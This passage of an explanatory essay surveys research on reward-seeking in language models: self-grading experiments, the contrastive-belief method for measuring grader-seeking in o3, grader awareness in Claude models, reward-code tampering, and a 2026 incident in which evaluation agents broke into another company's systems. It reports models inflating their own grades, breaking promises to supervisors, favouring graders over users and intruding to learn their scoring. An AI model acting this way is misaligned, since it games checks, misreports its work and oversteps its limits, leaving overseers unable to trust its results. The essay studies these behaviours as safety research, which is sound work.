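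On Hear This Idea, Michael Cohen gave a different argument for reward-seeking, based on capability. If the coin-collecting agent reaches a level where the coin is on the left, it should try whichever aim seems more plausible, getting the coin or running right, then see whether it gets a reward and adjust. An agent that is already certain it should run right cannot do this, so Cohen expects such agents to be limited in how capable they can become. Like his video-game example, this argument applies less directly to a language model that has finished training and no longer receives rewards. Cohen also thinks the dispute is partly about words. He would say that an agent believes reward comes from winning at chess, while others would say that it just wants to win at chess, and he thinks both descriptions fit the same agent.

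### Language models that grade themselves

David Africa and Hans Ethan Ting tested the incentive directly in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) by training models whose reward was the score they gave their own work. Developers increasingly use a model's judgements of its own output in training, so the setup partly resembles real practice.

They begin with a proof. The intended reward depends on the true state of the world, but the agent's actual reward depends only on its observation. Task actions can affect the observation only by changing the world. There is also a tampering action, $a_w$, that affects the observation directly. The proof makes three assumptions:

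1. The tampering action always gives an expected reward of 1, the highest possible.
2. No task action gives an expected reward above some limit $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1.
3. The tampering action is available in every state.

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of taking the action $a$ in the state $s$ and then acting as well as possible, with a reward $t$ steps away counting for $\gamma^t$. An agent that always tampers collects $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and no agent can do better. An agent that takes a task action first gets at most $r_{\text{task}}$ for it and at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ afterwards. So for every task action

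$$Q^*(s,a_w)-Q^*(s,a)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\Big(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big) = 1-r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

The discount factor cancels out, so a short horizon does not prevent tampering here. Even an agent that cares only about its next reward prefers to tamper, because tampering works immediately. Unlike Statement 1, the lemma does not include the agent's belief that tampering is possible. It describes the best behaviour in a known environment and leaves open whether a training algorithm would find that behaviour.

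Africa and Ting compared three arrangements of an experiment in which a model writes an answer and then grades it from 0 to 1. When the grade is the reward, the model can earn the maximum by giving full marks to nonsense.

| Arrangement | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

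The experiments used two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with about 8 and 7 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. They were trained using REINFORCE, with a running average as the baseline, for 500 rounds over 100 examples of each task.

The effect was largest for summaries. Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. With outside grading, both were about 0.20. Accuracy here means overlap in wording with a reference summary, so 0.20 does not mean that one summary in five was right. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 under Selfgrade and about 0.55 under Honest, where the grades had no effect on the reward. So the models overrated their summaries even when the grades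 didn't affect the reward, and linking the two added roughly another 0.37.

On film reviews, inflation under Selfgrade was only about 0.20. Under Honest, it was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic, where right and wrong answers are clear. Mistral still got about 75% of its sums right under Selfgrade while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable enough model may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward, but under Selfgrade a correct sum earned no reward by itself. Mistral could probably do single-digit arithmetic before the experiment and may simply have kept the ability.

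They also suggest that inflation was worst for summaries because a model expects little honest reward from an ambiguous task, which makes a guaranteed reward more attractive. The Honest results allow a simpler explanation: the models may already have been inclined to give their summaries high grades, so REINFORCE had more high grades to strengthen from the start.

The experiment shows that giving a model control of its reward can lead its behaviour away from the task. It doesn't show that either model aimed at reward, because a model with no concept of reward could have produced the same results. Each time a model wrote a high grade, the update made high grades more likely, which is all that Turner's account of training requires. The models also didn't have to discover the reward channel, since the prompt asked for a grade in every round. Because the reward depended only on the grade, the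 update gave no direct credit for a better summary, which may be why the summaries got worse.

Africa and Ting warn that separating grades from reward may not be enough for more capable models. A model that understood its situation could inflate its grades to influence whether its developers released it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Testing whether a model cares about reward requires changing what the model believes will earn reward, without rewarding the new behaviour. If the model's behaviour changes to match the new belief, past reinforcement of that behaviour cannot fully explain the change. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed such a method. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program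 in a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use.

The method trains the model to predict the text of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and academic papers, that all describe a world where some claim is true. One set might describe a grader that gives higher scores to code with list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. The documents describe only what the grader rewards, never how an AI responds, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

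If the model then used more comprehensions, it might only have inferred that its users liked them too. So the documents also give another party the opposite preference. This party can be the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a comparison, a fictional EU law. The researchers train two copies of the model, one with each assignment of preferences. If $f$ is the feature, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party, the measure is

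$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy's code has the feature. For example, if a copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time when the grader likes them and users don't, and 30% of the time when the preferences are reversed, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap.

They checked the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please.

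Højmark and colleagues then tested several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that rewarded capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, how much the model favoured one over the other changed comparatively little, so it had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

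Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and was then given a task that it could complete only by using that tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

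In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late model also broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any documents, so their main effect was to make it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. That is better behaviour, but it depended on the belief. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports a similar pattern when a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

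These results are much better evidence of reward-seeking than the self-grading experiment, because no reward followed from the new beliefs. However, the researchers tested mainly coding tasks, on versions of o3 without safety training, and they cannot rule out that some feature of the documents favoured the grader. Their definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that satisfies its grader only to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding retraining. And the model followed the grader's criteria rather than taking control of the grader, so it was not using a delusion box.

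Asking a model directly would be easier but less reliable. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised the choice between users and grader as a test. One decided to side with the users because graders would reward that.

Models' written reasoning provides some further evidence. In one transcript, a prompt asked a late version of o3 for an odd number but also mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, but on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

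Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity picked up signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training, and suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. A model can be aware of a grader without aiming for its approval, but the drop in reward shows that this awareness helped Claude Fable 5 earn reward.

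### Exploiting a test and interfering with the score

Most reports of misbehaviour in trained systems describe a model that exploits a flawed test. A coding model, for example, might write the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem. The test still works as its designers built it, so this is reward hacking but not wireheading. The model need not be thinking about reward either. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests to be skipped, which could be a narrow habit. Conversely, a reward-seeker may never exploit a test if it expects to do well by honest work. The number of exploits a model uses is therefore a poor measure of whether it aims at reward.

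Training a model to exploit tests seems to be connected with favouring the grader. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training changed far less, consistent with its trainers' view that it had learned the habit less deeply. Højmark and colleagues also cite a 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking as evidence that training on open exploitation makes models misbehave more in unrelated situations. Such training may teach a model that satisfying the grader differs from doing the task.

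There is less evidence of systems interfering with the measurement itself. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks, then gave it a chance to change the code that calculated its reward. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner argues that this supports his view, because a system that aimed at reward should have taken such an easy opportunity far more often. The result does show that a model that has learned to exploit tests can occasionally go on to tamper with its reward, but the model tested is now several generations old.

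In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the break-in seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation scored the agents, rather than at stealing answers. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks, so they could not earn any score through honest work.

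Turner has proposed a stricter test of whether reward has become a system's aim. After standard training, the system would have to skip the task for more reward in over 70% of cases, across varied situations, when it could have done the task without the extra reward. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. The version of o3 that answered 4 chose reward over the task, but it did not interfere with the grader. The agents in July did try to influence their scoring, but those with impossible tasks could not have chosen to do the task instead.

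Højmark and colleagues explain why more training could fail to remove reward-seeking. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts its grader behaves just like a model with the intended aim, so training has nothing to correct. If it predicts wrongly and developers penalise its behaviour, it may learn only what this grader rewards in this situation. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.
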